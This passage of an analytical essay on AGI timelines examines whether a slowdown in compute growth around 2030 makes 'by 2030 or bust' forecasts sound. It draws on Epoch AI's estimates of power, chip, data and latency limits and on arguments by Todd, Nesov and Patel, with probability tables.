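| 2032 | 0.35 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.59 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 2033 | 0.35 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0.47 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 2034 | 0.35 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 0.35 | 2.9% | 5.6% |

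Her median date for AGI is late 2035 with the stall, and would have been the middle of 2032 if growth had continued at 12x a year. The slowdown delays her median by about three years and the far end of her range by much more. She is 57% sure of AGI by the end of 2037, and would have been 99% sure with constant growth.

The taper changes the totals very little. She places 33% before 2031 instead of 36%, and her median comes about a year earlier, in late 2034. By the end of 2031 the two paths have gained the same number of OOMs. But the taper removes the cliff in the hazard rate, which stays between 9% and 10% until 2030 and then falls by about a point a year. A forecaster who expects a taper, which some evidence favours, therefore has no reason to treat 2030 as a deadline.

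The hazard rate climbs slowly during any period of constant growth because the even spread assumes AGI is certain by the twelfth OOM. Each OOM that passes without AGI therefore makes the next one more likely to be enough. Few forecasters believe in such a hard upper limit. Davidson's trials have none, so a forecaster who knew the chance per trial would have a flat hazard rate before the slowdown and a lower, flat one after it.

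The total before 2031 depends heavily on how widely she spreads her probability. It would be 72% over 6 OOMs and 22% over 20 OOMs. Growth is uncertain too. Aschenbrenner allowed 3 to 6 OOMs for the four years after GPT-4, and the same range for 2027 to 2030 gives a total between 25% and 50%. He also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress might stop if they found no way around it. If growth fell to 0.35 OOMs a year from the start of 2028, the total would be 18%.

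### Forecasters with a firmer view

An even spread suits someone with almost no idea how hard AGI is. Most people who have thought about it consider some distance most likely and give less probability to shorter and longer ones, which a bell curve describes better. The next table uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, which puts about two thirds of the probability within 1.5 OOMs of the centre. It omits the part of the curve below zero because the example assumes that AGI has not arrived by the start of 2027.

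| Year | Centre 2 OOMs away, stall | Centre 5 OOMs away, stall | Centre 5 OOMs away, taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2028 | 30.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2029 | 27.9% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| 2030 | 15.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| 2031 | 2.6% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| 2032 | 1.7% | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| 2033 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| 2034 | 0.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Total before 2031 | 93% | 32% | 24% |

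Someone who thinks AGI is about 2 OOMs away puts 93% of her probability on it arriving before the stall, so the limits on money, chips and electricity hardly affect her forecast. Her yearly probability is already falling by 2029 because most of her total probability lies in earlier years.

The forecaster who places AGI about 5 OOMs away gives it a 32% chance of arriving before 2031, close to the 36% from the even spread. By the end of 2036 her total is 83%, against 54% for the even spread. Her hazard rate falls from 23% in 2030 to 13% in 2031, as the argument predicts, but by 2034 it is back up to 22%. Since AGI has by then failed to appear at every level up to about 4 OOMs, and she never thought it likely to take more than 8, she gives each further OOM a high chance of being enough.

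So a fall in growth does not by itself push AGI into the distant future. The forecaster must also place a good deal of probability on AGI requiring many more OOMs than will have been reached by 2030. Anyone persuaded by "this decade or bust" should be able to explain why AGI might require that many.

Aschenbrenner's advice to put the most likely single year around the end of this decade has the same problem. With a bell curve of this width, the advice fails once the centre is more than about 6 OOMs away. A forecaster who puts the centre at 8 OOMs gives AGI less than a 1% chance before 2031 even with rapid growth, and her most likely year is 2041. A wider curve moves the threshold further out. The advice therefore suits people who are very unsure about the requirement or think it is modest. In 2023 Davidson was in neither group, and he expected the decisive growth in the 2030s and 2040s.

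### Near misses

If AGI needs slightly more effective compute than the world has when growth slows, it arrives slightly late. Each missing OOM takes 2.8 years at 0.35 OOMs a year, compared with 0.9 years at the old rate, so each OOM still missing at the end of 2030 delays AGI by about 1.9 years.

| OOMs needed from the start of 2027 | Arrival with constant growth | Arrival with a stall after 2030 | Delay |
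|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | September 2030 | September 2030 | none |
| 5 | August 2031 | December 2032 | 1.3 years |
| 6 | July 2032 | October 2035 | 3.2 years |
| 8 | May 2034 | June 2041 | 7.0 years |
| 10 | April 2036 | February 2047 | 10.9 years |

With the taper, a requirement of 5 OOMs brings AGI in July 2032, less than a year late.

How much this weakens the slogan "by 2030 or much later" depends on the forecaster. The one with the even spread gives a 36% chance that the stall doesn't delay AGI, 9% that it delays AGI by two years or less, 35% by two to ten years, and 20% by more than ten. The one whose bell curve centres on 5 OOMs gives a 27% chance of a delay of two years or less, because much of her probability lies just beyond the 2030 level. The slogan leaves out AGI in the early 2030s, the outcome she finds most worth planning for.

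The calculation also assumes the same growth after 2030 in every case. Systems that are 0.5 OOMs short of AGI would probably earn more money and do more of the research than systems that are 5 OOMs short, so investors would have more reason to keep funding them. For every requirement close to the limit, the delay would then be shorter than the table shows, though it is hard to estimate by how much.

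### One peak or two

The arithmetic rarely gives the bimodal forecast that "this decade or bust" suggests. With the even spread and a stall, the yearly probability is 9.0%, then drops to 2.9% and stays there for more than twenty years. With the taper, it declines gradually instead. Dwarkesh Patel's later term, "lognormal", fits better because a lognormal distribution has one peak and a long right tail.

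An exception is a bell curve centred 6 OOMs away, beyond the 4.3 OOMs gained by the end of 2030. The forecaster's probability per OOM is still rising when growth stalls. Her yearly probability reaches 9.8% in 2030, falls to 5.7% in 2031, and then climbs to 9.3% in 2035 as effective compute moves slowly towards the centre of the curve. These are two real peaks, but they are only five years apart, and they merge into one in 2032 if growth tapers instead.

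A second peak could come as late as the 2040s if compute growth recovered, for instance because new power plants and chip factories caught up with demand. If growth doubled to 0.7 OOMs a year in 2040, the forecaster with the even spread would raise her yearly probability from 2.9% to 5.9%. She would need a separate argument for the date of the recovery.

Many people who talk about two outcomes have two hypotheses in mind. Either scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, or AGI needs a new idea, which researchers might find at any time. Suppose a forecaster gives each hypothesis a 50% probability. If scaling is enough, she thinks AGI is about 2 OOMs away, with the bell curve and the stall from the table above. If AGI needs a new idea, she puts the chance of finding it at 3% a year.

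Her yearly probability peaks at 16% in 2028 and falls to 2.6% in 2031 and 1.5% in 2034. The mixture of two hypotheses has only this one peak, because a constant 3% chance spreads its probability over many decades, with slightly less in each year than in the one before. To get a second peak, she must expect the new idea around a particular date. If she expects it in 2045, give or take five years, her yearly probability is 15% in 2028, falls to 0.7% in 2034 and rises to 4.0% in 2045. She would need a reason to choose the 2040s over the 2030s or the 2060s, and not knowing when the idea will come doesn't give her one.

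Under the mixture, a year without AGI also changes how likely she thinks it is that scaling suffices. If she uses the constant 3% chance and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, she cuts that belief from 50% to 7%, because scaling would have had a 93% chance of producing AGI by then. Her hazard rate falls from 16% in 2030 to 5.5% in 2031 and then drifts towards 3%.

Most of that fall would happen even without any limit on compute. If effective compute kept growing 12x a year, her hazard rate would still be only 8.5% in 2031 and 4.3% in 2032, because the scaling hypothesis would have failed over more and more of the range where she expected it to succeed.

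## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of how far training could grow by 2030

Aschenbrenner worked out what the compute trend would require by 2030, but spent much less effort on whether chipmakers and power companies could supply it. Two months later, in August 2024, Epoch AI published the first detailed attempt to answer that question. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade.

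Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at about fourfold a year lead to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-2 about 2×10²¹, so the 2030 run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This comparison counts only raw FLOP, whereas the 300,000-fold jump that 80,000 Hours projects also includes algorithmic efficiency.

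Epoch AI then examined four things that could prevent such a run. For each, it estimated the largest run feasible in 2030, giving a range it thought 80% likely to contain the true value. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get only 10% to 40% of the available chips or power.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Relative to the 2×10²⁹ trend |
|---|---|---|
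| Electric power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 0.1x to 10x |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 0.5x to 25x |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 0.3x to 1,000x |
| Signal delay | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 15x to 500x |

### Electric power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that a run 5,000 times larger in 2030 would need about 200 times as much power, or about 6 gigawatts. It expected chips to do 4x as much work per watt by then, developers to gain another 2x by switching to 8-bit numbers, and runs to last 3x longer, which spreads the same energy over more time.

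The researchers estimated the power available for AI by subtracting other uses from total data centre capacity. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and would have about 90 GW by 2030 if that grew 15% a year. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary computing would use about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would get 8 GW, slightly more than the trend requires.

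Because AI gets whatever capacity is left over, small changes in total growth have a large effect on its supply. If capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, about 11 GW would be left for AI and 3 GW for the largest run. At 20% a year, the largest run would get about 15 GW. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable, and its final range for a single run was 2 to 45 GW.

A single site could probably supply only 1 to 5 GW, so developers might have to split a run between data centres in different regions. The chips would then have to exchange updates over long distances. Even over an 11,000 km fibre loop, a 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6×10³¹ FLOP. Cable capacity is a tighter limit, but engineers can lay more cables at modest cost.

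The estimate depends most on the assumption, which Epoch AI called conservative, that nobody builds power plants much faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting in 2024. Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Even in 2030, when chips will be cheaper for the same performance, supplying them with power would add only about 40% to their cost. The grid is harder to expand, because transmission lines take about ten years and new plants were waiting five years on average for a connection. A company that planned three to five years ahead and paid for its own plants could still get considerably more power than the estimate allows, so the top of the range is not a physical limit.

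### Chip manufacturing

A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would require nearly 20 million H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of their theoretical speed. If one developer can get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be close to 100 million. In 2024, forecasters expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s.

The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, rather than in silicon. Two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that class of chip. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers were expanding production at roughly similar rates, partly by converting lines that had made cheaper memory.

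Based on these plans, Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year, and that each new chip would be 44% faster than one from a year earlier. In its median projection, the largest run would have 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 20 million to 400 million), enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times the trend.

Production growth accounts for much of that spread. Over six years, 30% annual growth multiplies output by about 5, while 100% growth multiplies it by 64. With faster chips included, the assumed growth in computing power is 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI's newer figures in *AI scaling* show growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024, which is within that range.

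If TSMC gave all its most advanced capacity to AI chips, the limit would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2×10³¹ FLOP. After that, growth would depend on new factories. Epoch AI thought chip production would be harder to expand than electricity supply, because a few firms make nearly everything and new factories need a lot of money and specialised labour.

### Training data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, a finding about how to spend a given amount of compute efficiently. It prescribes about 20 training tokens for every parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token per parameter, so a dataset of D tokens supports a run of

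6 × D × (D / 20) = 0.3 × D² FLOP

Ten times as much data therefore supports a run 100 times larger. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. Training on the whole indexed web would support a run of 8×10²⁸ FLOP, a little under half the trend value for 2030. A run at the trend value would need about 800 trillion tokens, and growth of the web would supply most of the difference by 2030.

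Images and video could supply more training data. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI took each image or second of video to be worth 22 text tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. The true value could be anywhere from 2 to 290, and the estimate depends on this assumption more than any other. With today's web text, the formula gives a largest run of about 9×10²⁸ FLOP if the value is 2 and more than 10³¹ if it is 290. Nobody knew how much a model learns about reasoning from training on video, either.

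The range excludes synthetic data, which is text that AI models write to train other models. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the answers that pass a check. Epoch AI calculated that producing a full training set this way might use about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If the method works across enough subjects, that would delay the trend by six months, at 4x growth a year, but not stop it. In 2024 the evidence that it would work was mixed, and researchers worried that models trained on their own output might get worse.

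### Signal delay inside large clusters

More chips do not always make training faster. A model processes its data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Chips can share the work within a batch, but each layer of the network must wait for the layer before it, and each batch must wait for the adjustments from the previous batch. The shortest possible training time is therefore

time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

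Within a single server, signals and calculations take at least about 120 millionths of a second per layer for each batch. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take roughly a tenth of a second. With 60 million tokens in each batch, training would need about 230 million batches and last about nine months, the longest run Epoch AI allowed. That run would use 6×10³¹ FLOP. Signals between servers take longer, and including them lowers this limit to about 7×10³⁰ FLOP.

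The result depends mainly on batch size. Beyond some point, larger batches waste compute because the model learns little more from the extra examples. The batch size of 60 million tokens is a rumoured figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI assumed that larger models could use larger batches, which raises the limit about tenfold, but called this assumption speculative. Without that assumption, the low end of the range is 2×10³⁰, still ten times the trend value for 2030. Signal delay is very unlikely to limit training this decade.

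### What the result implies about 2030

Epoch AI considered the four limits together and concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

This estimate supports the early part of the argument, that several-fold growth can last until about 2030, though with considerable uncertainty. The low end of the power range is 2×10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend would pass in late 2028. The researchers also left open whether companies would want to spend the money, so they showed only that growth could last, not that it will.

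Epoch AI chose 2030 as the horizon before starting its analysis, and each range describes what suppliers could deliver by then. It did not find that growth stops that year, and suppliers would keep expanding afterwards. If Epoch AI's central growth rates for power held for one more year, the capacity left for AI would rise from 30 GW to about 39 GW. With chips doing 1.28x as much work per watt, the largest run could grow about 1.65x. The assumptions about chips would allow growth of 1.9x to 2.9x.

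That is much slower than 4x, which gives premise 3 some support. But the 1.65x comes from the conservative assumption about power plants, which is least reliable after 2030, when companies that started building in the 2020s would have had time to finish. 80,000 Hours goes further than Epoch AI by expecting current growth to end around 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* also goes further, predicting that once spending stops climbing, it would take 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the six or so years since ChatGPT. Both claims need evidence about money, which Epoch AI set aside.

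### The cost of a run at the limit and beyond

A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in three months would need 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that chip performance improves 44% a year while prices rise 10% a year, and estimated that the hardware would cost about $200 billion in 2030. Doubling the length of the run would halve the hardware cost. Power would add as much as 40% to the cost of the hardware.

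At Todd's ten-to-one ratio of cluster cost to run cost, the run would cost about $20 billion, far below Cotra's cap for 2030. The next table compares this run with one 100 times larger in the same year.

| | 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2×10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $200 billion | $20 trillion |
| Share of a year's US consumption ($18.75 trillion) | 1% | 107% |
| Power | 6 GW | 600 GW |
| Share of average US electricity output in 2023 (477 GW) | 1.3% | 126% |

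The power figures assume a run of about seven months and the hardware figures assume three months, so a developer could lower one row only by raising the other. The larger run would be unaffordable in 2030 at any length, because its hardware would cost nearly two thirds of US GDP.

Developers following the trend would not attempt that run until 2033. By then better chips would have cut the hardware cost to about $8 trillion, still about a quarter of US GDP. If developers held spending at $200 billion and waited for chips to improve, they would wait about 17 years, until 2047, or between 11 and 12 years at the faster improvement of 1.49x a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Without growth in spending, two orders of magnitude that take a little over three years on trend would take more than a decade, although better algorithms could make up part of the difference. This is better evidence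 for a slowdown than any of the four physical limits.

Epoch AI thought it possible that investors would spend trillions of dollars. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and investors who expected AI to do much of that work would have good reason to spend a few trillion on it. In an appendix, the researchers considered people who were sure that AI would automate the economy in 30 years and could shorten that to 20 by investing more. Such people should be willing to give up about a quarter of their consumption each year, or about $4.7 trillion in the United States. The researchers called their assumptions aggressive, and the calculation treats consumption after automation as infinite. It also assumes that more compute would bring AGI, and investors who doubt that would spend much less.

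### What changed in the 2025 report

Google DeepMind commissioned a follow-up from Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, which came out in September 2025. In 2024, Epoch had estimated what suppliers could deliver. For the follow-up, it assumed that existing trends would continue, worked out what that would require, and looked for reasons the trends might break before 2030. It found no single compelling one. It did not recalculate the four ranges, so its 2025 conclusion is less of an independent test than the 2024 one.

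The projected training run for 2030 fell to about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure and about 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The cost of the cluster stayed at about $200 billion.

The power requirement rose from 6 GW to about 10 GW even though the run became smaller, so each FLOP now needs more than three times as much power. Run length probably explains most of this. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to become three times longer, but by 2025 frontier runs seemed to have settled at around two months. Developers have little reason to train for longer, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, judged that power was unlikely to limit training before 2028 and that companies could probably solve the problem after that, for example with off-grid gas plants or solar panels and batteries.

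Epoch AI expected that training runs might use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Data became less of a worry as developers used reinforcement learning to produce much of their own. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of generated text. The researchers were still unsure how widely this would work outside subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

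Investment, which the 2024 work had set aside, later became a key uncertainty. Epoch AI found that companies' spending plans matched the trend until 2028. Beyond that, its case depended on AI revenue continuing to grow about 3x a year.

Another assumption from 2024 looks too generous. The 8 GW estimate assumed that the largest company would put 80% of its AI power into one run. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, the industry in 2025 split its AI power about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the largest company put a third of its AI power into the run, the same calculation would give about 3 GW.

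The 2025 report's most direct evidence on a slowdown near 2030 is in a footnote, where Epoch AI noted that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was under way. Epoch AI included the figure to show that runs still had room to grow, but it also helps to estimate when runs can no longer outgrow the compute stock, unless they become longer. With training compute growing 4x to 5x a year and the stock 2.3x, the share would reach 26%, the figure Epoch AI used in 2024, between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029. If the share can rise only to 11%, as an equal three-way split suggests, it would reach that limit more than a year earlier.

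## Three versions of the argument from spring 2025

Epoch AI had asked whether training compute could keep growing until 2030. Between March and June 2025, three writers asked what happens if the growth then slows, and each reached a version of "by 2030 or much later". In March, Benjamin Todd published the first version of his 80,000 Hours article, an introduction for newcomers to the subject. In May, Vladimir Nesov posted *Slowdown After 2028* on the online forum LessWrong. In June, Patel (2025) published *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay about the weaknesses of current systems that ends with the argument about 2030.

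Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their sources overlap. Todd and Nesov both use Epoch AI's data, Todd recommends Aschenbrenner's first chapter as the best case for rapid progress, and Patel repeats Aschenbrenner's phrase about this decade "or bust". But they differ on what limits growth, how far growth falls and what AI still lacks.

### What scaling could deliver first

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (the computation a finished model spends on a question), and agent scaffolding (software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can work through a long task). OpenAI had found that its reasoning model o1 became steadily more accurate on coding problems as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer.

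The newer drivers could grow quickly because they had started small. Todd estimated that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million of compute on the reinforcement learning for R1, and that the leading companies could spend $1 billion. He expected that within two years a company would have a base model with 500 times the effective compute of GPT-4, trained with up to 100 times more reinforcement learning than o1 and reliable enough to think about a task for the equivalent of a month. This rapid growth cannot be repeated, because reinforcement learning now takes most of the training budget and can grow only as fast as that budget does.

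Todd also explained why steady gains might produce sudden changes in usefulness. A model that completes each step of a task correctly 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time.

Nesov was less sure that reinforcement learning would scale. He suspected that it mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. He cited an experiment by Yue and colleagues that gave models many attempts at each problem before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. If that pattern held at larger scale, pretraining would limit how capable reinforcement learning could make a model.

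Pretraining would also run short of text sooner than Epoch AI's 2024 formula implied. Many recent models activate only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. Nesov thought the best ratio for such a model might be 240 training tokens per active parameter, instead of the 20 that Epoch AI had assumed. At that ratio, a run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had recently disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which would supply half the tokens for the 2026 run and a seventh for the later one.

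The worry about reinforcement learning has weakened since then, at least for subjects with checkable answers. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 an AI model saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned. Pretraining runs also grew over this period, so the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

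Patel had a different doubt, which more compute might not resolve. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts and pick clips, for example, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing their own mistakes and learning what he liked. A language model can learn his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He called the missing ability continual learning and saw no obvious way to add it to current models.

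If Patel is right, AGI partly awaits a new idea, and effective compute is a poor measure of how far away it is.

### Where the limits fall

Todd listed money first among the limits that would slow the growth of compute. By his count, each model generation has about 500 times the effective compute of the one before. When a reader questioned his costs, he estimated that the training run two generations after GPT-4 would cost $6 billion in 2028, the next $130 billion in 2031, and the one after that a couple of trillion dollars in 2034. He puts the cost of a cluster at ten times that of the training run, so the cluster for the 2031 run would cost about $1.3 trillion.

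Other limits would arrive at about the same time. Todd calculated that if AI chip sales stayed at their early 2025 level, the chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips by taking capacity from phone chips, but making fifty times as many would be very hard, because its total wafer output had been growing only about 10% a year. Spending on AI chips was doubling every year, and if output did too, it would use up that fivefold margin in a little over two years. Todd thought the supply of researchers would last slightly longer, with growth slowing in the early 2030s.

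Nesov examined one limit in detail, the amount a single company can pay for a single training system. He tracked the cost of the largest systems, starting with GPT-4's, and extrapolated the trend.

| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7×10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
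| 2028, projected | | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030, projected | | | $770 billion |

In this series, computing power rises 3.55x a year and cost rises 2.35x a year. Nesov called the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thought the 2030 one was probably impossible unless AI had crossed important thresholds of ability by then. He based this on the size of the market. Today's technology giants earn about $100 billion a year from products that are mildly useful to nearly everyone, and AI companies might earn a similar amount if their systems don't get much better. If they do, the relevant market is a share of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars. His limit therefore depends on how well AI works, as premise 3 does.

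Nesov and Todd assume almost the same price for compute. Todd's 2028 training run uses 2×10²⁸ FLOP on a $60 billion cluster, or $3 billion for each 10²⁷ FLOP, and Nesov's comes to $2.8 billion. They differ on how much a company will spend by 2028. Nesov's system would cost $140 billion, but he had doubts about that sum because the system would need a site of about 5 gigawatts, and in 2025 he saw too few signs that anyone was planning one for a single AI company. He thought 2 gigawatts in 2028 more likely, with the larger sites following between 2029 and 2031.

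Patel gave no calculation. He wrote that training compute was growing more than 4x a year and that chips, power and the share of GDP spent on training would each prevent that growth from continuing after this decade. Another LessWrong post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, puts the big slowdown at "2032+" but says it has already begun.

### How fast progress continues afterwards

If spending on the largest system stops rising, its computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. Compute would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

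That date assumes that no company's budget for a training system grows for two decades. A commenter on the post estimated growth from chip supply instead. If chip production grew 1.3x a year and the chips improved 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.56x a year. Nesov then reached almost the same rate from budgets. The biggest telecoms projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later a technology giant could invest about $80 billion a year. A similar rise would give an $840 billion training system in 2050 and bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. He predicted a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

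Another reader thought that even 1.4x might be too high, because chipmakers with stagnant revenue would also stop raising their research budgets. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but thought the long price trend was a reasonable starting point. All these dates also depend on reinforcement learning failing to scale and nothing else replacing it before 2045. Nesov said he didn't particularly expect that, but couldn't confidently rule it out.

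His figures cover only compute, whose growth falls by almost three quarters, from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15. As with Cotra's cap, growth in effective compute would fall much less, by about 40%, if algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3x a year.

Todd and Patel both expect algorithmic progress to slow as well. In Todd's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 50% a year. He wrote that the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take more than 14 years instead of 2.5, but this seems to be nearly double the correct figure. Effective compute would grow 2.25x a year, so a 500-fold leap would take just under eight years. Fourteen or fifteen years would be right if effective compute as a whole grew 50% a year. In its October 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours estimates that two years of progress would take five to seven, which fits the 2.25x rate.

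Patel expects progress after 2030 to come mostly from algorithms, with the easy discoveries already made, "at least under the deep learning paradigm" (the use of many-layered neural networks). He leaves open whether another approach has easy discoveries of its own.

The effect of a slowdown may also take time to appear. One reader of Nesov's post argued that companies need a while to learn how to use much larger clusters, and that algorithmic research wouldn't slow immediately. By that reasoning, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies froze both their compute and their hiring, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. A forecaster who accepts this should have the yearly probability of AGI fall a couple of years after spending does.

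### The dates and the odds

Todd simplified his conclusion to two scenarios. Either AI with transformative effects arrives by about 2030, or progress slows, leaving systems that are excellent at clearly defined tasks but unable to do long, open-ended work. He gave each about 50%, though his estimate for the first moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He suggested watching for the point when a team of researchers is more than twice as productive with AI as without it, as a sign that AI was contributing enough to AI research.

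He described one way the slow scenario could come about. If AI stays poor at messy work, its revenue may not justify training runs that cost more than $10 billion. Progress would then slow after about 2028, before growth reached any physical limit. Competitors would catch up with the leading models, cutting the profits that would have paid for the next run.

Todd cautioned that "hybrid scenarios are also possible". Scaling could slow gradually, or a war over Taiwan could delay it by several years, and either could push AGI into the early 2030s. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. The caveat deserves more weight than its place in the article suggests, because on most assumptions, if AGI narrowly misses 2030, it arrives in the early 2030s. The October 2026 revision treats this outcome as a separate scenario.

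Todd drew his yearly probabilities as a curve and asked readers not to quote exact numbers from it. The curve rises until about 2027, then declines gradually to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s. Slower growth explains only part of that decline, since a fall from 12x to 2.25x a year cuts the yearly probability to about a third. Todd also thinks there is an even chance that AGI will already have arrived, which halves the probability again, to about a sixth. To get to a tenth, he must expect growth to slow further or think that AGI probably needs only a few more orders of magnitude.

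Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal" because he expected the chance per year to fall once the growth of compute ends. He conceded that "or bust" was a catchy way of putting this, though he also wrote that the yearly probability "craters". He then named two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
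- By 2032, AI can learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work.

He gave reasons not to expect either one much sooner. An AI practising a two-hour computer task has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and developers have no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the internet's text. Even the apparently simple idea of training models on checkable problems took two years to develop, from GPT-4 to o1. In support of the 2032 date, he argued that seven years is a long time in AI, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier.

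His 2032 date does not fit well with a steep fall in yearly probability after 2030. Suppose his yearly probability for on-the-job learning is level until the end of 2030 and then falls by two thirds. To reach 50% by the middle of 2032, he would need to give it a 46% chance of arriving before 2031. Yet he found it hard to see how this could happen "within the next few years". If the yearly probability didn't fall, the chance before 2031 would be 39%, and any lower chance would mean that the yearly probability rises in the early 2030s. He may think researchers will work out continual learning with time, whatever happens to compute. In that case, the end of the compute boom gives him much less reason to expect a steep fall.

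Patel calls his distributions "super wide" and considers superintelligence in 2028 plausible. He thinks the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s if his bets are too early.

| | Todd, March 2025 | Nesov, May 2025 | Patel, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on growth | Money, then power, chips and research staff at about the same time | Money for one training system, with text running out at about the same time | Chips, power and share of GDP, unranked |
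| When it binds | 2028 to 2032 | 2027 to 2029 | After 2030 |
| Fall in yearly growth | As an illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each slow from 3x or more to 1.5x | Compute slows from 3.55x to 1.4x, later revised to about 1.55x | No figure |
| Progress afterwards | Slower gains in compute and algorithms, unless AI takes over enough of the research | Cheaper chips and slowly rising budgets | Mostly algorithms, with the easy discoveries gone |
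| Probability by period | About 50% by 2030 for AI that contributes to AI research; lower in the 2030s, lower still in the 2040s | None given | For on-the-job learning, 50% by 2032; for AGI, a steep fall in the yearly chance after 2030 |

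## The objection that compute growth will slow gradually

Todd, Nesov and Patel all expected fast growth to meet its limits within a few years of 2030. Many forecasters accept those limits but expect growth to slow gradually before it reaches them. In their view, each expansion of AI computing takes longer to plan and build than the last, so growth starts to slow before 2030 and keeps slowing for years afterwards, while new chip factories and power plants gradually come into use.

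In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, annual growth in the world's AI compute falls gradually from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. The main cause is a shortage of capacity in EUV lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, compute and research staff also grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the later part of the forecast over more years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its slowdown on OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030.

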